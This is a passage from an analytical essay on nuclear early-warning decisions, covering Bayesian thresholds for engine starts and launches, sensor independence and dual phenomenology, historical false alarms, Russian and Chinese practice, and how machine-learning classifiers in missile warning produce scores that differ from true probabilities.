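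Intelligence can reasonably inform the prior, but giving it the same weight as a sensor is much harder to justify. One alert of the display conference type would raise the probability of attack to 99 percent only if the estimate from intelligence were already about 95 percent for that day. Blair also reported that NORAD was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a positive sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. But sensors fail for ordinary reasons too, so an outage would usually be weaker evidence than a detection.

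### How probable is probable enough?

A probability does not settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability of an attack, F the cost of acting when there is no attack, and M the extra loss from failing to act when there is one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better when

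p > F / (F + M)

Standley, Nuño and Sharpe use an equivalent test in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*. They multiply the prior probabilities by the costs to get a critical likelihood ratio. Under this test, a leader should act only if the signal's likelihood ratio is higher. This version makes it easier to see how strong the evidence has to be.

M covers only the losses that acting would prevent, which may be a small part of the damage from a nuclear attack. Starting bomber engines can save the aircraft and their crews. Launching land-based missiles lets the country use missiles it would otherwise lose, and perhaps destroy weapons the attacker has held back, but it does not stop the warheads already on their way.

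Suppose losing the bombers on the ground (M) is 10,000 times as bad as a needless engine start (F). The threshold for starting engines is then a probability of attack of about 1 in 10,000. In calm conditions, the probability is well below that threshold after a display conference on a possible threat and above it after a threat assessment conference. The 10,000 ratio is invented, but anyone who starts engines for a threat assessment conference and not for a display conference is acting as if M were between 2,700 and 78,000 times F.

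Launching missiles by mistake would be worse than failing to launch them during a real attack. Marsh points out that commanders can recall bombers but not missiles, and a mistaken launch would probably bring a real nuclear attack in return. If a mistaken launch is 100 times as bad as losing the land-based missiles, leaders should launch only if the probability of an attack is above about 99 percent. To reach that threshold from the 58 percent in the crisis example, they would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 70. After the same kind of alert in calm conditions, they would need a ratio of about 270,000.

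Some would dispute that M is so small. Blair (2014) argues in *Mad Fiction* that neither superpower could risk waiting out a nuclear attack during the Cold War, because a small number of weapons could have killed its leaders or cut them off from their forces. On that view, failing to launch might mean losing the ability to retaliate. If M were as large as F, the threshold would drop to 50 percent, and the 58 percent would justify a launch.

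The threshold therefore depends partly on what forces a country has. Schelling called for strategic forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" (Schelling, *Meteors, Mischief, and War*). If submarines and their communications can survive an attack, a president loses less by waiting and can demand stronger evidence. Survivable forces may do more to prevent a mistaken launch than better sensors, because they help even when the sensors are wrong.

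### What a few minutes are worth

The choice is often between acting now and waiting for more data. If the new data will settle whether an attack is under way, the only loss from waiting comes from acting late in a real attack. If that loss is d and the probability that an attack is under way is p, the expected loss from waiting is p × d. Waiting is worthwhile if this is less than the expected loss from the better immediate choice.

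In the bomber example, after a threat assessment conference in calm conditions, starting the engines now has an expected loss of about 1 unit. If a minute's delay would mean losing a tenth of the bombers in a real attack, d is 1,000 and waiting has an expected loss of about 0.4 units, so it is better to wait. If the delay would mean losing half of them, the expected loss from waiting is about 1.9 units and the crews should start the engines.

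For a missile launch, d is close to zero until the last moment when an order would still work. A president whose deadline is minute 17 gains almost nothing by ordering a launch at minute 11, and might learn something important in those six minutes. This assumes the order goes through without delays, so in practice the president would want some margin.

New data are worth waiting for only if they could change the decision. If the crisis alert has raised the probability of an attack to 58 percent, a confirming radar report would raise it above 99 percent only if radar wrongly confirmed fewer than about 1 in 70 false alerts. Whether radar is that reliable depends partly on how independent it is of the satellites.

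Marsh estimated that a second kind of sensor would detect a land-based missile 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. If carrying out a launch order took three minutes, the president would then have 17 to 21 minutes to decide. If it took six, the president would have 14 to 18 minutes. For a submarine-launched missile, the president would have at most three minutes, and none if carrying out the order took six. Her figures for land-based missiles are much longer than the seven minutes in Blair's 2019 timeline, mainly because he allowed ten minutes to send the order and get the missiles out of their silos, as well as more time for briefings.

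Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, compare launching on satellite or radar data alone with launching only when both report an attack. They estimate in their appendix that American leaders facing land-based missiles would most likely have about 20 minutes to decide if one sensor were enough, and 15 if both were required. For missiles from a nearby submarine, leaders would most likely have about three minutes with one sensor and practically none with both. Requiring a second sensor therefore reduces the decision time by about a quarter for land-based missiles and eliminates nearly all of it for a nearby submarine launch.

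Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries would require two kinds of sensor in calm periods but accept one in a crisis. This makes some sense because the prior is higher in a crisis, so leaders need less additional evidence. But the worked example suggests that one alert would still not be enough to justify a launch.

*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) estimated that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 percent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. That probably overstates the chance of war. Marsh had criticized an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assuming that war would follow if officers took too long to resolve one. The 1986 study also treated unresolved conferences as serious indications of attack,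 so its 50 percent figure is better understood as the chance that leaders would face an alarm their officers had not yet explained. Marsh concluded that accidental war was not very probable if leaders waited for detections from two kinds of sensor, but significantly more likely if they did not.

### When to warn: Pearl Harbor

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) modelled an intelligence analyst's choice between warning now and waiting. They applied the model to the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American intelligence had last picked up radio signals from the Japanese aircraft carriers on 26 November, when the carriers seemed to be in home waters, and detected none after that.

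The model divides the Pacific into triangles and tracks the probability that the carriers are in each one. Every half day, it updates these probabilities to account for continued radio silence. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the probability of silence at 80 percent if the carriers were at home or in the open ocean, 50 percent if they were near a target, and 20 percent if they were in Japan's Pacific island territories. Their starting probabilities, based on documents from 1941, were 9.5 percent that the target was Oahu and 85.5 percent that it was Manila Bay.

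They set the loss from a surprise strike on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert at 0.00001. An alert is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack within the two days the fleet needed to prepare is more than about 1 in 100,000. With these inputs, the best date to warn of an attack on Oahu was 2 December, five days before it happened, when its probability was still too small to see on their graph. Even on 6 December, the model's probability of an attack there within a week was only 2.5 percent.

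This is the engine-start argument on a larger scale. A precaution that does little harm can be right even when an attack is very unlikely. The result is weaker evidence that the model would have saved the fleet, because Blum and Paté-Cornell decided for themselves how bad each outcome would be, and they acknowledge that there is hardly any evidence that commanders in 1941 judged the outcomes the same way. The alert would also have come later if they had assumed that the carriers were more likely to pause on the way.

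Blum and Paté-Cornell consider what would have happened if a listening station had picked up a signal on 1 December suggesting that the carriers were in the northern Pacific. The probability of an attack on Oahu would have risen, but further days of silence would have brought it back to its earlier level. A single signal had a lasting effect only if the analyst treated it as nearly certain, so they recommend that a separate team challenge any claim of near-certainty.

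The model does not fully apply to nuclear warning, because it assumes that an attack will come sooner or later. "No alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature", they write. The assumption was reasonable for Japan in late 1941, when American leaders considered war inevitable. But a nuclear attack may never come, so an alert may be simply false rather than premature. This matters a lot for any irreversible response and little for precautions that have almost no downside.

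### Can anyone supply the numbers?

Standley and colleagues had no real attack from which to measure the detection rate, so they set it at one, reasoning that most detection systems come close. An error in this rate is unlikely to matter much when interpreting an alert. If the sensors caught only half of all attacks, the odds of an attack after an alert would be half as high, and the 58 percent probability in the crisis example would fall to 41 percent. A tenfold error in the prior would make a much bigger difference.

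The detection rate matters far more when a sensor shows nothing. Suppose the probability of an attack is 58 percent after a satellite alert, but a radar that should be able to see the missiles does not. If the radar would miss only 1 attack in 100, the probability falls to about 1 percent. If it would miss half, the probability falls only to 41 percent. Officers were right to rely on working sensors that detected nothing in 1979 and 1980, but how much weight such evidence deserves depends on a miss rate that peacetime tests can only suggest. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, raises a similar concern about American nuclear strikes, arguing that official methods of estimating the reliability of weapons and command procedures may give commanders false confidence about how both would perform under attack.

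The prior is harder to defend because reasonable people can choose very different ones. Standley and colleagues used data on wars since 1816 to estimate that NATO has about an 8.8 percent chance of being attacked each year. That figure is much too high for this purpose because it includes conventional wars, most of them far smaller than a nuclear war. Using it as the prior would give a 1 in 31 chance that a threat assessment conference in calm conditions was responding to a real attack, compared with 1 in 2,700 in the worked example.

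Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has written about nuclear risk, replies that estimates can be useful even if they are accurate only to within a factor of 10 or 100. The table above supports this for its two decisions. Whether the chance of attack in a crisis is 0.1 percent or 10 percent per day, a threat assessment conference justifies starting engines but not launching, if the threshold for launch is 99 percent. Decisions with thresholds in between, where a mistake would be serious but not catastrophic, depend on the guessed chance of attack.

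Another response is to use a range of values. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck acknowledge that with so little evidence the figures may be "fuzzy", and they ask how much this should matter when the stakes are so high. If a leader only wants to minimize expected loss in a single decision, a prior that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent has the same effect as one of exactly 1 percent. But a wide range makes waiting for better information more valuable.

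People do not usually treat unclear odds this way. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) found that many act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than their best estimate. This caution is little help with a nuclear warning, because whether an officer leans toward launching or waiting will depend on whether they most fear a surprise attack or an accidental war. The decision theorist Ben-Haim avoids probabilities and looks for the option that still meets the essential requirements if the estimates are badly wrong. For a country whose submarines can survive an attack, that would favor waiting, because the country could still retaliate and would avoid starting a war by mistake.

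The third objection is that no president will do this arithmetic in a few minutes. According to Blair, General Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, described a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model would be no use in those minutes if someone had to build it from scratch, since the Pearl Harbor example required about 14,000 probability estimates, most of them produced automatically.

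Planners can do most of the assessment before a signal arrives. Blum and Paté-Cornell suggest assessing whole classes of signals, so that an analyst only has to recognize which class a new one belongs to. In the same way, planners could decide in peacetime which protective steps a single-source detection justifies and rule out a launch on that evidence alone. But they risk building their own preferences into the rules. Butler said that official policy was to be able to absorb the first wave of an attack, but that this was never accepted "at the operational level".

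## What counts as confirmation, and when is a second sensor really independent?

If planners decide not to launch on a single detection, they have to decide what would confirm an attack. The United States uses dual phenomenology, which requires both infrared and radar sensors to report the attack. The second report adds a lot if the two sensors are rarely wrong at the same time, but almost nothing if whatever caused a false report from one would also have caused a false report from the other.

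### Heat and echoes

An infrared satellite can give a false alarm when it detects something hot or bright other than a launch, such as a fire, an aircraft afterburner or sunlight on clouds. A radar needs a solid object, hot or cold, so its false alarms often come from objects that aren't missiles, such as the moon, which caused one in 1960. A radar also can't detect anything below its horizon.

Satellites and warning radars are mostly fooled by different things. A bright cloud that fools a satellite gives a radar no missile to track, and the moon, which can fool a radar, has no exhaust plume for a satellite to detect. Officers can also check the two sensors' details against each other, because a satellite shows where and when a missile took off, while a radar track shows where it is going and roughly where it came from. If the two agree on the time, place and number of missiles, that is much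 stronger evidence than two alarms that went off within ten minutes of each other.

Neither sensor can detect what the missile is carrying. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* points out that no one can be certain whether a strike is nuclear until the end of the missile's flight. Dual phenomenology can therefore confirm that a missile is coming, but not that a nuclear war has begun. For that, the United States has satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction requires commanders to assess every detonation separately, even if they have already judged earlier ones to be real.

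### How American officers confirm a launch

Hart and Goldwater expected the coastal radars to pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and the northern radars to pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes later. According to Barrett and colleagues, officers usually hold a threat assessment conference when a satellite reports a launch and a radar confirms it, and NORAD reports high confidence only if more than one radar confirms the launch.

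The conferences of 1979 and 1980 do not fit that description well. One began with a single unconfirmed radar report, and two began with false data from NORAD's computers. Officers evidently convened the conference on weaker grounds than the rule suggests, so the number of conferences is a poor measure of how often a radar has wrongly confirmed a satellite's report.

Hayes explains that the 2011 instruction also gives officers a way to track whether dual phenomenology is available. They rate the infrared and radar systems separately by how much of the "threat area" each covers. Red means less than 25 percent, yellow means 25 to just under 75 percent, and green means 75 percent or more. Even when radar is rated green, up to a quarter of the area can have no radar to confirm a satellite's report.

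The regional warning service also requires stereo coverage, which means that two satellites must be able to view an area from different angles before its coverage counts as fully adequate. The second view helps locate a missile in three dimensions. It should also prevent some false alarms, because sunlight that a cloud reflects toward one satellite will usually miss the other. But stereo coverage is not dual phenomenology, because both satellites measure heat.

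In the instruction, "assured" warning means that the regional service prefers speed over certainty. The unit that detects a launch opens a voice call, the First Detect First Report conference, and reports whether there are one or several launches, the country they seem to come from and, where local rules require it, the areas at risk. It then checks that each command on the call has heard the report. The Missile Warning Center determines whether the data are real and follows up with a summary that includes a worst case and identifies any information the Center knows to be false. If the launch never happened, the unit cancels the report by data message and again by voice.

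Troops can take cover before anyone has confirmed the launch. Hayes worries that an error in the regional service could spread to the strategic one through the equipment they share. He infers this from the design of the two services and cites no case of it happening. Their workload can change quickly. Hayes puts a quiet shift at Buckley at six to 20 missiles, while countries at war may fire hundreds in a day.

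### What changed after June 1980

Before the chip failure of June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of a missile attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds. Hart and Goldwater call this an interim change and do not explain the exceptions.

NORAD also changed its own equipment:

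- Engineers added software that follows each message through the system and checks that the outgoing version matches what went in.
- They added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short code from the contents of a message and the receiver repeats the calculation. A mismatch shows that something altered the message on the way.
- NORAD's staff got a display of the messages they were sending to other command posts, and an alarm that sounded if one of them reported an attack.
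- The message that tested the lines no longer had spaces for numbers of missiles. It reported only the state of the communication system.
- A separate test center, with no physical or electrical connection to the NORAD complex, began work on 29 September 1980. Programmers could now test software without using the live warning computers, as they had in November 1979.

Nearly all of this protects data after they leave the sensors, so it doesn't help against satellite errors. Comparing feeds would probably have prevented the engine starts of June 1980, but only the satellites and the coastal Pave Paws radars sent their data directly to all four command posts. The northern radars reported only to NORAD, so Strategic Air Command had no direct feed to check their tracks of intercontinental missiles against.

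### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose two sensors each raise a false alarm on 1 of every 1,000 days. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same day once in a million days (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), or about once in 2,700 years.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors. Engineers call this share the beta factor. The shared causes produce a double false alarm in 0.05 × 1/1,000 of periods, or 50 in a million. The remaining false alarms coincide by chance in about 0.9 periods in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, or one double false alarm every 54 years.

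The effect on a decision is easier to see in the crisis example, where an alert had raised the probability of an attack to 58 percent. The table shows the probability after a second sensor also reports an attack, assuming this sensor never misses a real attack.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Double false alarms per million periods | Probability of attack after the second detection |
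|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 11 | 99.2% |
| 5% | 51 | 96% |
| 20% | 201 | 87% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 58% |

With a launch threshold of 99 percent, a second detection is enough if the sensors share 1 percent of their false alarms, but not if they share 5 percent. In the bottom row, the second sensor is a copy of the first, so its report adds no information.

Better sensors don't solve this problem unless they also reduce false alarms from shared causes. In the 5 percent case, halving the false alarms peculiar to each sensor would reduce double false alarms only from 50.9 to 50.2 per million, while halving the shared ones would reduce them to about 26. If the common cause also affects a third sensor of the same quality, all three will give a false alarm together about 50 times in a million, rather than the one in a billion expected if they were independent.

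The 5 percent is only an example, and engineers can't measure the real figure from peacetime experience. In this case they would have to wait about 54 years for the first double false alarm, and the equipment would have changed long before then. They have to look for shared causes in the design instead.

Hayes (2018), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, summarizes a 1987 argument by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary. Carter thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to give the same false report on the same day unless they had a common way of failing. He also warned against adding too many sensors. Conflicting data were "not an aberration, but the norm", and more sensors could mean more conflicts and more complicated software to process them. He thought this could make both false alarms and missed attacks more likely.

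### Causes that two sensors can share

A common-cause failure is a fault that makes reports from several supposedly separate sensors wrong together, even though the sensors themselves may be working perfectly. If officers in November 1979 had treated two matching entries on NORAD's display as two sources, they would have confirmed a nonexistent attack on the basis of a single piece of test software.

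The Soviet Union had a similar accident on 13 January 1978, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). During a senior Communist Party official's visit to a radar site in the Far East, the site's commander demonstrated the system by running the combat computer in training mode, without telling his superiors. The training data showed missiles coming from China. The alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's, and officers canceled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. The command centers all got the warning from the same radar site, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

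Communication lines can also be a common cause of false agreement. The chip that failed in June 1980 happened to give the command posts different missile counts, but a component that added the same false missiles to every message would have made the counts match.

A shared model is harder to notice. Suppose a radar's software uses the satellite's estimate of a missile's path to decide which faint echoes to keep. This speeds up the search and may help the radar find real missiles it would otherwise miss. But it also makes the radar more likely to find a false track where the satellite reported a false launch. The radar's report then partly repeats the satellite's. Two programs can also make the same error if they rely on the same library of past launches and both misjudge a rocket that is not in it.

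Sensors can also agree because they have detected a real event that is not an attack. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 had a hot motor and a solid body, so a satellite and a radar could both have detected it correctly, but their agreement would not have been evidence of an attack. Better sensors do little to prevent this kind of mistake. The radar operators needed the launch notice that Norway had sent, and Podvig thinks it most likely never reached them.

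Several of these problems coincided on 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis. Hayes's 2018 summary of research by Scott Sagan describes an improvised network of radars that was watching for missiles from Cuba. A radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, was running test software that simulated a Cuban launch when a real satellite appeared on the screen. Nobody had told the operators to expect a satellite. They reported a missile, and Strategic Air Command received the warning. The other radars that might have contradicted the report weren't working, which left the network with only one sensor. The alarm ended when the predicted time of impact in Florida passed without an explosion.

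### When silence is evidence

If a working sensor detects nothing, that counts against an attack only if the sensor would probably have detected a real one by then. When a radar hasn't had time to detect any missiles, the lack of a detection is no evidence either way.

In Bruce Blair's timeline, ground radars detect Russian missiles 10 to 15 minutes after launch. Suppose detection is equally likely at any moment in that window, and the radars miss 1 attack in 100. In the crisis example, if the radars have detected nothing by minute 10, the probability of an attack is still 58 percent. It falls to 41 percent at minute 12.5 and about 1 percent at minute 15, two minutes before the president's deadline. For a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast, the lack of a radar detection may not become strong evidence against an attack before the president has to decide.

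The sensor also has to cover the right area and be able to detect the right kind of attack. A radar system with a green rating might miss a single missile coming through the uncovered quarter of its area, but a large attack from many places would almost certainly cross the part it does cover. Similarly, Podvig (2002) judged in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that Russia's system could detect a massive attack but was unreliable for individual launches. The lack of an alarm from such a system would have been good evidence against a massive strike but poor evidence against a single missile.

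A sensor may also report nothing because it has stopped working. American regional warning units must report any outage that lasts, or seems likely to last, more than two minutes. Officers can therefore tell a long outage from an empty sky, but two minutes is a large part of the time available. A useful check is whether the sensor still detects objects known to be there. Most American warning radars also track satellites, so a radar that fails to detect a satellite due overhead is probably missing other objects too.

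In a war, a second sensor may detect nothing because the enemy has blinded it. Postol (2022), a physicist who studies missile defense, illustrates how a nuclear explosion at high altitude could do this to a radar. X-rays from the explosion would ionize the air 60 to 80 kilometers up, and the ionized air would absorb the radar's signal. Russian operators feared such an explosion in 1995, and after one, an empty radar screen would not have ruled out an attack.

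Ordinary weapons can also leave a radar's condition uncertain. Ukrainian drones attacked the Russian warning radars at Armavir on 23 May 2024 and apparently damaged both. More than two years later, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2026) still did not know whether they were working again, although its *Early warning* page lists them as operational. Russian officers presumably know, but the uncertainty matters to outsiders who are counting on Russia's radars to show that an alarm is false.

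### Russia: radar, satellites and explosions

Soviet engineers also planned to check satellite and radar warnings against each other. Podvig (1994) describes a two-layer design in which a warning would come from at least two sets of detectors using different physical principles. But the Soviet Union never completed its radar network, so it could not apply this requirement strictly.

Geography was a bigger obstacle. The United States has radars far forward, in places such as Greenland, but Soviet radars stood on Soviet territory and would have detected incoming missiles late. The Oko satellites could not detect launches from submarines, according to Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2015), and Podvig argues that even satellites that could would have added little time. A rule requiring detection by both satellites and radar would often have delayed a decision until after the first warheads had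 landed.

The Soviet Union apparently planned to confirm an attack warning by waiting for the first warheads to explode. Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) reproduces notes by Gennady Khromov, who worked for decades on the commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry. He wrote that leaders could order retaliation during an attack only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. When an alarm came, they could issue a "preliminary command", which made a launch physically possible but did not order one. They would then wait for sensors to detect explosions. Podvig calls this "a dual phenomenology of sorts", with the explosions as the second source.

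An explosion is far better evidence of an attack than a radar track, but it could still be an accident, and Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated after a single one. Waiting for explosions before retaliating would have meant losing much of the land-based force. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, which planners considered enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

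If this account is right, the alarms of 1983 and 1995 were less dangerous than many people think. Podvig also disputes part of the usual story about Stanislav Petrov. The first alarm in 1983 seems to have reached the General Staff automatically, so Petrov could not have kept it from his superiors. He contributed by then assessing the alarm as false and telling them so. Podvig doubts that Boris Yeltsin used his nuclear terminal during the 1995 alarm, and cites evidence that officers demonstrated it to him the next day.

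The evidence for Soviet restraint is fairly good but narrow, coming largely from Khromov and a few other insiders. Podvig acknowledges that there are almost no documents on Soviet accidents. He also accepts that launching on warning was technically possible, even if the procedures were built around waiting. Blair believed that neither superpower could risk waiting out an attack.

Present Russian practice is less certain. The 2020 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to "reliable data" on a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Neither version, as Podvig quotes them, specifies how many sensors make data reliable. He thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, since the geography that led Soviet planners to wait has not changed. According to an older Russian study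 quoted by Barrett and colleagues, the system can send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, but with stricter criteria and a longer tracking time than when satellites detect the launch. These requirements are a sensible way to compensate for a missing sensor, but the signal still relies on a single kind of evidence.

Russia may not always have had satellites that could confirm a detection. Its last two working Oko satellites failed in late 2014, and it then had none for some time. The newer Tundra satellites are hard to assess from outside. In December 2025, Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2025) concluded from their orbits that perhaps only one still worked. Two weeks later, Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2026) partly withdrew this conclusion after other analysts pointed to radio signals and to four satellites shifting their orbits together, which looked like a planned maneuver.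 Four satellites should be enough to cover possible launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten.

In 1994 Podvig thought the gaps in the radar network made the satellites more important. He has since come to see the satellites as useful but not crucial, because Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions anyway. But if Russia has abandoned that procedure and would now launch on warning, the condition of its satellites matters a great deal.

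### What fusion adds and what it can hide

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one track or assessment. CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* explains that limits on frequency and power can restrict a radar either to tracking objects or to telling warheads from other objects, so American missile defense draws on several radars. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, add that fusion reduces the effect of errors in one sensor, keeps the system working if a sensor fails, and can speed up detection.

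Fusion can also find attacks that sensors working separately would miss. Suppose a satellite picks up a faint signal that is 20 times more probable if there is a launch than if there is none, which is a likelihood ratio of 20, and a radar picks up a faint echo with the same ratio. If each sensor's alarm threshold is a ratio of 100, neither triggers an alarm. If their errors are independent, software that combines the signals can multiply the two ratios to get 400 and trigger one. This matters most for cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, which give off much less heat than a ballistic missile and may never produce two clear detections.

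The same multiplication gives a badly wrong answer when the signals are not independent. With a prior probability of 1 percent, one signal with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability to 17 percent, and two independent ones raise it to 80 percent. If the second signal is the first one arriving by another route, the correct answer is still 17 percent, but software that treats it as new evidence will report 80. To avoid this, the software needs a record of which sensor, model or document each signal came from.

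The sources of a combined likelihood ratio matter even when the calculation is right. A combined ratio of 1,000 might come from a satellite signal of 40 and a radar signal of 25. It might also come from a satellite signal of 2,000, halved because the radar detected nothing when it probably should have. An officer who sees only the final figure can't tell these cases apart. In the second case, the radar has failed to confirm the satellite signal, and a single satellite fault that the designers overlooked would invalidate the warning.

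Keeping the original data also lets people check the software. In 1983, Soviet operators could look at the satellite's picture as well as the computer's result. According to Podvig, the picture did not confirm the launches, which contributed to Petrov's judgment, and investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult light. The picture came from the same satellite, so it was not a second sensor, but it was a separate check on the software.

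A warning center can use a fused track to find missiles and predict where they will land, and still show what each type of sensor detected by itself. But officers with a few minutes to decide may look only at the single high-confidence figure. Requiring two separate detections guards against this but loses some speed and sensitivity.

### What Chinese writing suggests

China has built both large warning radars and infrared satellites, so it has the equipment for dual phenomenology. But Richter and Tom, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, think it probably lacks a rule requiring confirmation from both kinds of sensor. The US Department of Defense believes China intends to use these sensors to launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first warheads explode.

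Richter and Tom draw their evidence from Chinese technical and military writing. In several studies, researchers connected to the Chinese military try to recognize ballistic missiles by combining measurements from many sensors, in some cases with AI. Other studies cover ways to suppress false alarms in infrared satellites. Richter and Tom found few proposals for procedural safeguards that might slow a response. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the Chinese writers worried mainly about missed detections, an emphasis that American military analysts did not share. More recently, a Chinese military institution praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that had slowed command and control.

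Chinese experts know about the danger of false alarms. In 2021, a writer in the military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation, and in 2024 the retired colonel Zhou Bo warned that keeping nuclear forces at higher readiness would make false alarms more likely. But Richter and Tom think China hopes to reduce the risk more through better technology than through rules.

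The evidence that China prefers speed is stronger than the evidence that it lacks a confirmation rule. A government would probably keep its rules for confirming a nuclear attack secret, so their absence from engineering journals proves little. Research on fusion doesn't settle the matter either, because the United States fuses satellite data at its ground stations and still requires a second kind of sensor. Richter and Tom concede that fusion is compatible with dual phenomenology and that outsiders can't judge China's requirements with high confidence.

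They say they would change their minds if they saw evidence that fused results only advise officers and are not the basis for nuclear use, or that software assesses each type of sensor separately before anyone combines the results. More discussion of false alarms among China's leaders would also make political safeguards more likely. By April 2026, they had found few such signs in Chinese publications.

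## How does machine learning change the errors?

Machine learning programs a computer with examples instead of explicit rules. The older way to build a missile detector is to write rules for how hot a launch should look and how fast it should climb. With machine learning, an engineer gives a program thousands of past signals, each labeled as a launch or as something harmless, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until it can tell the two apart. Such a program can be very good at sorting familiar signals, but it is less reliable with unfamiliar ones, and no one has ever recorded the signals of a nuclear missile attack.

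### What is in use and what is planned

American missile warning very probably uses machine learning already. On 23 September 2025, a squadron at Buckley Space Force Base accepted FORGE, new software for processing satellite data. Its developer, SciTec (2025), said the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack", which makes the system much more sensitive and able to detect stealthier threats sooner. Space Operations Command described the same delivery as faster, more accurate and more automated, without mentioning AI. SciTec's claim is probably true in some form, because it was describing software its customer knows well, though it had a commercial reason to emphasize the AI. In Firefly Aerospace's *Firefly's SciTec Achieves Operational Milestone for U.S. Space Force FORGE System*, SciTec's president adds that AI helps process satellite data from all orbits in real time. Neither company explains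 whether the models classify signals as launches or only do more modest tasks, such as cleaning up images.

C4ISRNET reported in January 2024 that Northrop Grumman was developing software to remove false missile tracks from the data of the Space-Based Infrared System, with delivery planned for early 2025. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. It also reports that the software assesses dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, and that in a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80 percent of the false ones and kept every real event.

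It is unclear whether anyone uses this software today. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also expected it to enter service in 2025, but the Space Force does not seem to have announced that it did. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still used the phrase "if successful" about the software. FORGE has meanwhile taken over data processing at Buckley, so the filter may have become part of FORGE, or the Space Force may have dropped it.

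The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If 6,500 events a month included 1,200 false alarms for each real one, there would be five or six real launches a month, but Hayes gives a figure of six to 20 missiles for a single quiet shift at Buckley. The two figures probably measure different things, and the safest conclusion is that false tracks greatly outnumber real ones.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 it asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), this software would combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, then issue "confidence-scored alerts" to analysts or directly to automated systems. The unit wants results within five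 seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. That speed would be useful for missile defense, but it would do little for a president waiting for radar confirmation, because the radars still could not detect the missiles for another ten minutes or so.

ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) lists a more worrying requirement, that the software give high-confidence notifications about objects that are close together even when the data is degraded. A well-designed system should become less confident as its data gets worse. If the unit rewards companies for high confidence without checking whether it is justified, it could end up with software that stays confident when its data is poor.

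Other uses are still proposals or guesses. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine sensor data in ways that reduce false alarms and confirm threats sooner. Because the details are classified, they inferred this partly from official statements, such as one by STRATCOM's commander calling AI "central" to modernizing NC3. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, wrote in June 2025 that the public did not know how any country used AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control (Lin, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). SciTec's announcement a few months later added only slightly to what the public knew.

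### From a signal to a score

A program that sorts signals into categories, such as "launch" and "not a launch", is called a classifier. It starts by turning the signal into numbers, such as brightness, speed and rate of climb. It multiplies these by weights it learned in training and adds up the results, usually through many layers of calculation, to get a raw score z that can be any number. A last formula squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

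score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 4.6 gives 0.99. The system raises an alert if the score is above a threshold that engineers have chosen.

A classifier's score of 0.99 estimates, at best, how often similar signals were launches in the training data, which is not necessarily the probability that a new detection is a launch. If half the training examples were launches, the training set began at even odds, so a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, implies a likelihood ratio of 99. If the same classifier is then used where there are 1,200 false tracks for every real one, the odds that a track scoring 0.99 is a real launch are 99 to 1,200, a probability of about 8 percent.

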